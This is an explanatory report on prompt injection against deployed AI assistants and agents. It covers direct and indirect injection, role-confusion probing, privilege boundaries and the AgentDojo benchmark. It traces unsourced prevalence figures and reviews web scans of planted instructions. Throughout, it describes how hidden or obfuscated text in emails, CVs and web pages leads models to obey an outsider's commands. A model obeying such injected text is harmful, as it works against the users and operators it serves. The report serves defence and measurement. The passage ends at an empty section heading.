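# Prompt injection in production AI deployments: how common it is and how well privilege boundaries and other defences hold

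## What prompt injection is and why deployed systems are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied as data makes a language model follow instructions that came from neither the operator, who builds a product on the model, nor the user of that product. For example, an operator might build a recruiting system that instructs a model to score each CV against a job's requirements and then pastes in a candidate's CV. If the CV contains hidden instructions to approve it, the model may do so. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example to explain the problem to security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay the centre published in December 2025.

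In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, released a new list of the main dangers in language-model applications. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, despite fairly few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

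Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which the model GPT-3, asked to translate a passage into French, followed the instructions in the passage instead. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that developers were already building software this way, by combining a fixed instruction with whatever the customer typed. Within days, people were getting a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to post absurd and threatening replies.

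These were cases of direct prompt injection, where the hostile text is in the user's own message. Five months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, where the hostile text is in content that the system retrieves. An attacker can put instructions on a web page or in a social media post for a search to retrieve, or email them to an assistant that reads mail. An attacker can also put them in an image. The researchers tested indirect injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when they were hidden from the user.

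Indirect injection is usually worse than direct injection for a deployed system, because the user becomes the victim and the attacker needs no account, only a way to put text where the system will read it. Security people call such text untrusted content, meaning any text or media that someone other than the operator or the user could have written or altered. This includes most of what an office worker reads in a day.

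People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past a model's built-in safety rules, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. In his running series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) uses the term only for attacks on applications that join trusted text to untrusted text. OWASP's 2025 list, however, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has classified jailbreaking as direct injection, which Willison (2026) considers a mistake.

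Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. An injection can override safety rules that an operator has written into the prompt, and jailbreaking techniques can help an injection get past a filter. But the distinction matters to anyone buying a defence, because a filter trained on jailbreaks would find nothing to recognise in an injected request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to some address. The request is an attack only because a stranger wrote it, and an employee might ask for the same thing on any working day.

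Some attacks fall just outside the definition because they harm an agent without instructing it. An agent is a language model that has tools and decides for itself which to call. In August 2026 Willison discussed an attack on a coding agent that ended with malware running. He later accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed an instruction from the website involved, and settled on the term "confused environment attack".

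### How one context comes to hold everything

As a hypothetical example, a company gives its staff an office assistant that reads their email, web pages, and files shared with them by people inside and outside the company. The assistant has tools that search private files, send mail, edit the calendar and fetch web addresses.

An employee, Dana, asks the assistant to summarise the overnight email and enter any meetings in the calendar. The software around the model first assembles a text. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and a description of each tool, followed by Dana's request. The software tags each part with its role, such as system or user, and converts the whole text into tokens, which are integers that stand for fragments of text. The model extends this sequence, called its context, by computing which tokens are likely to come next.

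Here the model extends the sequence with a tool call, which is a request for the software to carry out an action, in this case fetching the unread messages. The software fetches all twenty, appends them to the same sequence, tagged as tool output, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. The next output depends on the system prompt, Dana's request and the twenty emails, any of which may come from a stranger. If one email contains a request to send the latest contract to an outside address, nothing in this process stops that request from influencing the next tool call. The loop continues until the model produces an answer for Dana, and the software adds every web page or shared file it fetches along the way to the same sequence.

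A model can follow instructions in retrieved text even when no attacker put them there. In June 2024, Willison reported on a chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a gerbil. Its developer had connected it to the documentation of one of Willison's software projects. The software searched the documentation for relevant passages and found release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. It pasted that passage in beside the question, and the model followed the instruction.

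Role tags are meant to prevent this. Developers train models to give system text precedence over user text and to use tool text as information without obeying it. But the tags are tokens in the sequence, and a model gives them only as much weight as it has learned to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured that weight in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could detect only the tag's effect.

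They then took 200 real conversations and put user-written text inside tool tags, much as happens when a web page contains a hidden command. The probe still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and that of "tool" at no more than 20 per cent, so the wording outweighed the label. If tags governed the model's processing, the probe should have registered almost no user text. It also registered system text less and less as system text the further down the context it appeared, and extra system tags made no difference.

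These internal readings also predicted whether an attack would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the readings identified the injected command least strongly as user text to 70 per cent where they did so most strongly.

The probes covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Injections can also fail even when models lack a reliable marker. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded no more than 2 per cent of the time against most models. They explain that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks, which is of limited help against unfamiliar ones.

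### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to query databases, and a carelessly written program builds its query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then get it executed, and may be able to read or delete the entire database. Prompt injection appears to exploit the same mistake of putting trusted and untrusted text in a single string.

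Databases have a proper remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine treats that text as a value and never as a command, whatever characters it contains, so the defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

Willison at first hoped for parameterised prompts in language models, with one slot for the instruction and others for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had separate slots for "instruction" and "input", and that injections in the second still worked. Separate slots help little if the model processes their contents in the same way. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, claimed to know how to beat SQL injection but to have "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023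 Willison thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

David C argues more generally that database software can enforce a separation between instructions and data because executing instructions is a different operation from storing or looking up data. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from the text so far. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to favour genuine instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these methods all add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. The essay concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be.

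It recommends comparing the model instead to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the operator has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and should keep the model out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

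This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. The measurements by Ye and colleagues support it only in part. A probe can learn to read role tags from the model's internal state, so the model does represent some distinction between instructions and data. But that distinction is weak, and an attacker's wording can override it. Ye and colleagues leave open whether different training or design could make it strong. Until somebody shows that it can, an operator has to plan for some injections getting through.

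The history of SQL injection is a reason not to wait to address prompt injection. David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL but few had dealt with the risk. Defaults improved only after a decade of leaks.

### Privilege boundaries, and how researchers score a defence

An operator who cannot make the model ignore hostile text can still limit the effects of the model's output. David C equates the possible impact of an injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A privilege boundary reduces that worst case by limiting what the model can read or do. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so it holds whatever the model outputs. For example, the company's mail server might refuse any message from the office assistant to an outside address. A line in the system prompt forbidding such messages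 is not a privilege boundary, because it is just more text in the model's input.

Claims about defences usually come with an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. A figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it counts, because they can differ widely. Suppose each malicious email has a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who can send 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The attack success rate against the same defence is then 1 per cent by attempts and about 63 per cent by scenarios.

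The other number to ask for is utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes with the defence in place. An assistant that refuses every tool call would stop most attacks, but it would also fail so many legitimate tasks that Dana would stop using it.

Much of the published evidence reports both numbers on the same benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces, each with working tools and invented data. The agent receives a user task, such as summarising the day's appointments. An injection is placed where an outsider could realistically have put text, such as the body of an email, and contains instructions for a different task, such as sending a security code to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gave 629 security cases in the first version.

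| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The Workspace suite is the closest to the office assistant. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated workplace to determine the outcome, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

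The benchmark measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the injection achieves its goal. Some results pool several attacks and count a case as a successful attack if any of them works, which gives a higher rate than any single attack would.

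The AgentDojo scores from 2024 are out of date. No model then completed as many as 66 per cent of the tasks, even without an attack. The benchmark is still in use and has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at more than 900 pairings of user and injection tasks, while *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on the same four suites. Scores from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable, and the choice of attack matters at least as much. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could keep adding attacks, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against an attacker who adapts.

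## Checking a prevalence figure before relying on it

AgentDojo measures how agents behave in simulated workplaces, so it cannot show how many deployed systems are vulnerable to prompt injection. The most repeated statistic is that 73 per cent of production AI deployments have prompt injection weaknesses, but nobody who repeats it cites an audit that produced it. The claim that often appears beside it, that only 34.7 per cent of organisations have dedicated defences, comes from a survey question about buying software.

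### Four quantities that all get called prevalence

The vulnerability rate is the share of tested deployments in which testers got an injection to work. The encounter rate is the share of pages, messages or prompts reaching AI systems that contain an injected instruction, which researchers estimate from web scans and traffic data. The incident count is the number of recorded cases in which an injection affected a real system. Surveys measure a fourth quantity, the share of respondents who say that they worry about prompt injection or that their organisation has experienced it.

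These can differ enormously for the same system. Suppose the office assistant at Dana's company reads 50,000 messages a month, one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and each injection has a 1 per cent chance of working. The assistant then meets five injections a month and obeys one about every 20 months. A tester who was free to keep trying would call it vulnerable, yet the company would more likely than not get through its first year without an incident. Asked in a survey whether the company had experienced prompt injection, Dana's manager could honestly answer yes, because of the five a month, or no, because none had worked. (An attacker who had singled out the company would not keep to five a month, so the average is a poor guide to that risk.)

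A vulnerability rate also depends on how hard the testers try, because small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they did for the attacker who sent 100 emails. If every deployment had a 1 per cent chance of failing on any one attempt, testers who made 10 attempts on each would report a vulnerability rate of about 10 per cent, and testers who made 130 would report 73 per cent. The rate also depends on the testers' goal, because making a chatbot talk like a gerbil is much easier than making it forward a contract. If no current model resists every injection, readers can learn little about the systems from a vulnerability rate published without the testers' goal and effort.

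Counts of incidents and flaws have a different problem, which is that they lack a denominator. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes an OWASP report that catalogues breach reports, vendor advisories and CVEs (entries in a public register of software flaws). The headline's "most" can only refer to a share of known cases, so it doesn't show how many deployments had no failure, or had one that nobody noticed.

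### Tracing the 73 per cent figure

The security company Vectra AI, in *Prompt injection explained*, credits OWASP with the finding that prompt injection appears in "over 73% of production AI deployments assessed during security audits". The obvious place to check is the prompt injection entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks. That entry defines the attack, recommends seven kinds of mitigation and describes nine scenarios, but it contains no prevalence figure and mentions no audits of deployed systems.

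Hive Security also credits OWASP, and adds that the deployments were "assessed in 2025". But OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition in November 2024, so it cannot include audits from 2025. *The 73% Problem*, a March 2026 post by Tiamat, credits "OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10", but OWASP (2026) did not publish that list until 3 August. Tiamat describes itself as an autonomous AI security analyst.

The later 2026 edition does not appear to supply the number either. Invicti's detailed summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), describes a ranking that combines a practitioner vote with incident records, but it mentions no audit of deployments. In an OWASP release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called the 2026 edition the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, so earlier editions are unlikely to contain audit results.

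Other writers credit Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*. Elad (2026) says in *Prompt Injection Statistics 2026* that Cisco found weaknesses in 73 per cent of audited production deployments, but the reference list gives only names such as "Cisco" and "arXiv". SoftwareSeni repeats the claim and adds that it held "regardless of model type". AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) gives the same source on a page labelled "High Confidence". AppSec Santa's *AI Security Statistics* cites Elad's magazine, so its reference leads to another page of statistics.

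Cisco's own summary of its report gives two survey percentages: 83 per cent of organisations planned to deploy agents, and 29 per cent felt ready to do so securely. It also mentions research on how well open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, resist jailbreaks and injections. That research tested models rather than deployments, and the summary doesn't mention an audit of deployments or the number 73. The summary is only a preview, so the number could still be in the full report, but none of the writers who credit Cisco gives a page or explains which deployments Cisco audited and how.

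Even if the 73 per cent figure is in Cisco's full report, it probably did not start there. orchestrator-dev's *The Hidden Attack Surface* (2026), dated 10 January, states that 73 per cent of production systems are vulnerable. Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026) places the release of Cisco's report in the last week of February. Unless somebody edited the January page later, the figure predates Cisco's report. The January page gives no source for it either. It refers in general terms to threat modelling with OWASP's frameworks and to an analysis of incidents, but threat modelling lists what could go wrong with a system and does not produce a percentage of systems.

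Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* has almost the same sentence as Vectra AI and also credits it to OWASP, but it says prompt injection appears "consistently" across deployments assessed during audits, where Vectra AI gives a number. One company may have copied the other's sentence and added or removed the number, or both may have borrowed from a third text. No earlier version of Obsidian's page with a number has turned up, so the resemblance does not identify the original source.

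The claim attached to the 73 per cent figure also changes. Elad's article applies it to audited deployments, alongside a separate claim that over 70 per cent of tested language models are vulnerable. Tiamat first says that 73 per cent of production systems are vulnerable, then that 73 per cent of enterprises deploy weak defences, and finally that 73 per cent of those defences don't work. Elad and SoftwareSeni also quote a fall in attack success from 73.2 to 8.7 per cent when developers layer several defences. Someone may have mistaken the 73.2 per cent attack success rate for a vulnerability rate, but this is a guess.

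The true share of vulnerable deployments could easily be above 73 per cent if testers made enough attempts. But the 73 per cent figure has no sample, test or author behind it, so it doesn't belong in a risk assessment. Attributing it to OWASP or Cisco is worse, because readers will assume that somebody did the research.

### The 34.7 per cent figure

Vectra AI states that only 34.7 per cent of organisations have deployed dedicated defences against prompt injection. It gives no source for the figure and places it directly after Cisco's 83 and 29 per cent, so readers would probably take it for a third Cisco finding. The figure matches one from a survey of 100 technical decision-makers by the technology news site VentureBeat, published in *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. Respondents' companies ranged from startups to firms with more than 10,000 employees.

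VentureBeat asked respondents whether their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". A company that had written its own filter should have answered no, and so should one that had removed its assistant's ability to send email outside the company, although that is a stronger protection than most filters. A company that had bought a product to block abusive language could have answered yes with no defence against an injected request for the sales figures. The result measures how many organisations had bought and implemented this type of product, and it can overstate or understate how many were protected.

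The remaining 65.3 per cent includes both people who said no and people who could not confirm their organisation's status. VentureBeat counts both groups as a no when it concludes that nearly two-thirds of organisations running AI systems operate without dedicated protections.

The 34.7 per cent figure also cannot come from 100 equally weighted answers. Thirty-four out of 98 would produce it, so perhaps two people skipped the question, but VentureBeat does not explain. If the sample of organisations was random, the margin of error is about nine points either way, which puts the true share somewhere between 25 and 44 per cent. However, VentureBeat does not describe how it found its respondents.

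Who answers a survey also matters a good deal. ASIS International's *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts* reports a survey in which 65 per cent of top executives, but only 35 per cent of staff, said their organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse leading to data leaks and prompt injections. The same question could have produced a reassuring or an alarming headline, depending on which group was asked. Tiamat writes that 67 per cent of enterprise teams report having defences, nearly double VentureBeat's figure, but gives no source.

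### Surveys of what organisations have experienced

Readers can at least compare surveys when the publisher gives the question and the sample, as the investment firm Georgian does in *The Governance Gap*. TechNadu's *AI-Native App Boom Creates Security Blind Spots and Major Security Risks* reports on a survey by the software company Harness, and Aona's *AI Security Statistics 2026* summarises IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute carried out.

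| Survey | Sample | What counted as a positive | Share | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 252 technical decision-makers | Prompt injection or a jailbreak in the past 12 months | 14% | Invests in software companies |
| Harness, as told by TechNadu | 500 security practitioners | Having "already experienced" prompt injection, or problems from jailbreaking and vulnerable code | About 75% | Sells application security |
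| IBM, as told by Aona | 600 organisations that had already suffered a data breach | A breach of an AI model or application | 13% | Sells security products and services |

Georgian's figure and Harness's differ by a factor of five, although both supposedly describe how many organisations have experienced prompt injection. The period may explain part of the gap, since Georgian asked about one year and TechNadu's wording sets no limit. Differences between the respondents may also contribute, because security staff see blocked attempts and test results that other managers never hear about, and the word "experienced" covers these as well as successful attacks. In Georgian's survey, 40 per cent reported a hallucination that caused a business error, nearly three times as many as reported an injection or jailbreak. But people tend to notice a business error and may miss a successful injection.

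IBM's 13 per cent and Georgian's 14 per cent are not comparable, despite being close. Every organisation in IBM's sample had already had a breach of some kind, and the 13 per cent includes AI breaches with causes other than prompt injection. Aona, which sells tools for monitoring employees' use of AI, warns that IBM's figure does not estimate how common AI breaches are across all enterprises. It also warns that first place on OWASP's list reflects a judgement of priority, not an incident rate.

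In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15 per cent of respondents reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year. Injection was among the most common types, along with data leakage and biased outputs, so at most 15 per cent had an injection incident. That figure is low for a company that sells defences against prompt injection. An Intelligibberish headline gives a much higher figure, with 88 per cent of companies reporting AI agent security incidents, but the text below it specifies "confirmed or suspected" incidents, and the figure covers incidents of every kind.

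None of these surveys establishes how many systems an attacker could exploit. They are more useful for learning what organisations notice, and Georgian's is the best for this because it prints its question, which covers only one year. Even so, its 14 per cent is better read as the share of respondents who knew of an injection or jailbreak than as the share of organisations that had one.

### Telemetry, penetration tests and bug bounties

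Telemetry, which software collects automatically from running systems, doesn't depend on what survey respondents know. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses telemetry from more than 1,200 organisations. Orca took the data from the cloud security platform it sells, so the organisations in effect selected themselves by using it. Woo (2026), in *2026 State of AI Security*, dates the data to the second quarter of 2026 and reports that the platform examined AI software packages, services, agents, model endpoints and the surrounding cloud infrastructure, on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

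Orca found that 51.5 per cent of the organisations it studied had adopted AI to build custom applications. It also found that 80 per cent of deployments on SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running machine-learning models, still had all five core insecure default settings switched on. Software can read these settings directly, so the result is easier to trust than one based on a manager's recollection. But insecure settings, unpatched packages and exposed credentials are not prompt injections. The 80 per cent figure also covers only SageMaker, which many customers use for models that never read text from strangers.

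Orca's data are relevant to what happens after a prompt injection succeeds. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email can do more damage if it runs beside an exposed credential or has broader permissions than it needs. The findings are a sensible reason to check a deployment's settings, but they shouldn't be quoted as the share of AI systems open to injection, even though the report's title makes it easy to read them that way.

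Penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission, should be the best source for a vulnerability rate, because someone attempts the injection. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have the same advantage. But the evidence in circulation from both is weak. SoftwareSeni cites a "1-in-3 exploitability finding" from Siemba, a penetration-testing company, without explaining what it is a third of. In an article reposted on longform.social, Sokhey of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, says AI applications produce a disproportionate number of high-risk issues. Sokhey sees the reports, so the claim is useful, but it doesn't give a rate, and HackerOne benefits when companies look for such issues.

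Elad's article does include "vulnerability rates" by industry and credits them to HackerOne:

| Industry | "Vulnerability rate" | Bounties paid |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and e-commerce | 40% | $5.75 million |
| Telecommunications | 36% | $890,000 |
| Computer software | 24% | $9.74 million |
| Financial services and insurance | 21% | $4.09 million |
| Cryptocurrency and blockchain | 14% | $953,505 |

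Elad never defines the rate, and nothing in the list connects it with prompt injection or even with AI. But a reader who sees these figures in an article on prompt injection will assume that two in five retailers' AI systems are vulnerable to it. Bounty data would need careful handling anyway, because companies choose whether to run a programme, which systems to include and which flaws to pay for. Outside researchers also choose where to spend their time, so a high rate may reflect weak systems or a generous programme.

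The closest thing to a published audit is Tiamat's analysis of 287 production deployments that reported having defences. Tiamat counts a bypass in 138 of 143 deployments that relied on lists of forbidden phrases, 71 of 78 that used a second language model as a detector, 31 of 52 that used rate limits or timeouts, and 2 of 14 that isolated the system. The total is 242 of 287, or 84 per cent, yet Tiamat presents the table as an illustration of "the 73% problem". The post does not explain how Tiamat chose the deployments, whether their owners agreed to testing or what counted as a bypass, and it ends by advertising Tiamat's own assessments. The table should not be relied on until someone can see the method. Its ranking of defences is believable, since isolation limits what an injection can do while a phrase list only catches known wording, but the same reasoning could produce that ranking without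 any testing.

### Questions to ask of any prevalence figure

Anyone who meets a new figure, in a vendor's presentation for example, can put the following questions to whoever published it.

- What is it a percentage of? The answer might be deployments, models, organisations, survey respondents or attack attempts. A percentage of one cannot stand in for another.
- Who picked the sample, and from what? Customers of a security company, firms that have just had a breach and systems whose owners asked for an audit can all differ from the average deployment.
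- What had to happen for a case to count? For a test, this means the goal, the number of attempts and whether the testers could revise an attack after it failed. For a survey, it means the exact question, the period and the treatment of people who did not know.
- When did the publisher collect the data, and on which systems? Providers replace models within months, so a result from last year may describe a model that nobody runs any more.
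- Does the citation lead to a document that contains the number? If it ends at the name of a respected organisation, without a page or a link, the figure has no source yet. Comparing publication dates takes a minute and can be enough to rule out a supposed origin.
- What does the publisher sell? A commercial interest does not make a figure wrong, and security companies hold much of the relevant data. It is a reason to check whether "unprotected" simply means "has not bought this kind of product".
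- Would a different number change the decision? If an assistant reads mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone, its operator should limit what it can do whether the industry's vulnerability rate is 40 per cent or 90.

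## Measuring how often AI systems meet injected instructions

Outsiders don't need access to a deployment to estimate how often AI systems meet injected instructions, because much of what these systems read is public. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) gives the best estimate so far. It reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses.

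### Searching 1.2 billion pages

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a few billion web pages each month. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 crawl, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a single website). Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected known injection wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, and swapped in alternative verbs and nouns to produce 3,963 phrases. They searched each page for all the phrases in a single pass.

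The search produced 27,860 matches, but more than half were not injections. Tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. To remove these, the researchers grouped matches that had the same wording, surroundings and position in the page, reviewed the groups by hand, and checked the unresolved cases individually. Two reviewers split the work, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each. The researchers accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before a page, because such a phrase has no ordinary reason to be there.

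The final count was 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. Neither rate is precise, because the injections are clustered. One template, which asks for a story, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts, and four others each appear on several hundred pages of a single host. If those two hosts removed the story template, the page rate would drop to about 7 per million.

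The study also gives a larger total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages of 2,042 hosts. This includes results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that index servers by scanning internet addresses. The researchers searched these services only for their phrases, so they had no count of servers without a match and could not calculate a rate. They calculate prevalence from Common Crawl alone, but their abstract puts the combined total beside the 1.2 billion addresses. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point, reports the combined total as the scan's result. Dividing the combined total by the size of the crawl overstates the page rate by about a fifth and the host rate sevenfold.

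### Who planted them, and what for

Site operators planted 9,731 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl (81 per cent), and put more than half of those in HTTP headers. People who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting jobs, planted another 2,124, and people commenting on forums, blogs or social media planted only 220. An injection on the web is therefore usually a site owner's message to any machine that reads the site, and much less often a stranger's attack through someone else's page.

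The aims fit this picture. Khodayari and colleagues labelled them for the combined set of 15,387, and one injection could have several labels.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by asking for garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
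| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

The most common template asks for random numbers, and one page asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. Much of this is probably a protest against scraping, since a site owner who objects to AI companies collecting text can do little to stop a crawler but can try to spoil what it collects. The injections meant to expose bots often have a practical use. For example, an employer may hide an instruction in a job advert so that an application written by an AI agent contains a telltale phrase.

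An operator with private data to protect would worry most about the smallest category, the 13 attempts to extract system prompts or keys. Another 157 injections, listed in the table as disruption, contain commands such as deleting a database, which would matter if the agent could run them. Khodayari and colleagues judge that both kinds mainly target customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems.

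The researchers also looked up the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection. This figure may overstate how long injections usually last, because the method could only find those that had lasted until October 2025. When the team checked again in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, so a blocklist of known pages would need frequent updating.

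### Hidden text, and how often models obeyed it

About 87 per cent of the injections in the combined set were invisible to a person looking at the page. Some 70 per cent were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. The rest were in ordinary page elements, where site owners mostly hid them with tiny type, matching colours or overlapping objects. The researchers confirmed only 236 as visible.

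Plain visible text was far more common in data from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, where it made up 38 per cent of delivery methods. The two teams probably define visibility differently. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if it lay outside the visible part of the window or if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, an accessibility threshold that legible grey text can fail. Unit 42 counted lines in page footers as visible, although many readers never scroll that far.

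Whether an injection reaches the model matters more to an operator. At least 45 per cent of the Common Crawl injections were in HTTP headers, which don't reach the model if the software passes it only the page's text.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow injected instructions, using 100 pages that each contained a different injection. They gave each page to 13 models in four forms and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every answer by hand and found that the model had followed the injection in 81 trials.

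| Form of the page | What the model received | Obeyed | Failed to run properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The text with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The markup, including scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed injected instructions most often when given plain text, at 8.0 per cent of the time compared with 2.4 to 3.4 per cent for the other groups. According to the researchers, markup shows the model that a sentence came from a comment or an invisible element, and without it the sentence looks like part of the article.

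Failed trials complicate this, because many HTML pages and raw responses were too long for some of the models, and a model that fails cannot obey an injected instruction. But excluding those trials would raise the HTML rate only to about 1.4 per cent and the raw rate to 0.3 per cent. Snapshots rarely failed and still had a rate of 1.1 per cent, so preserving structure seems to help. It is an easy change for an operator whose software strips pages to text, but it is not a privilege boundary.

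The two closed models flagged the injection in 25 per cent of trials and the small models in 5 per cent. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it, for instance by switching to German as instructed.

These compliance rates are rough guides at best. The models had no tools, and a model that produced random numbers instead of a summary counted as obeying, though it might have refused to send an email. Each distinct injection counted once, however many pages it appeared on, so the rates do not describe the average injected page. The closed models were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, and their results are a poor basis for predicting how the strongest current systems would behave.

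### What a phrase search misses

A phrase search finds an injection only if the injection contains one of the listed phrases. The email asking Dana's assistant to send the latest contract to an outside address contains none of them, so the search would miss it. It would also miss most injections in other languages.

Attackers can evade exact matching even when they use familiar wording. Unit 42 found a scam page that put invisible characters between letters, substituted lookalike letters from other alphabets and split sentences across several page elements. It also encoded some instructions and decoded them only after the page had loaded. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search could not detect instructions inside images or sites that show an injection only to AI agents. They present their result as a lower bound, and nobody knows how much higher the true rate is.

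Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections they found are attempts to replace the model's task outright. But many of their search phrases are commands to do exactly that, so the finding is close to circular. The compliance rates may also understate how often injections work, because the phrases come from published attacks and, as Ye and colleagues noted, models learn to recognise familiar attacks. Injections that the search missed might well work more often.

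### Google's scan and the question of sophistication

Google (2026) published its own scan of Common Crawl on 23 April, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The scan also began by searching for common phrases. Google's model Gemini then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results. Using Gemini saves a great deal of human work, but Gemini has to read the injections it judges, so one that misled it might never reach a reviewer.

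Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to deter AI agents, and guidance that site owners wanted AI summaries to include. It also found attempts to steal or destroy data, which it classed as malicious. Google gave no counts for any of these, so its scan does not show how often AI systems encounter injected instructions.

Google did report that detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace at which they would triple in a year. The rise is some evidence of growing interest, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. Google does not give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The clumping in Khodayari and colleagues' data is another reason for caution, since one site owner can add hundreds of pages at once by putting an instruction in a page template.

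The few attempts to steal data that Google found looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. This may well be true, but Google's search started from well-known phrases, which makes crude injections easier to find than careful ones. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Google acknowledges both limits, and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

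### Cases from security companies

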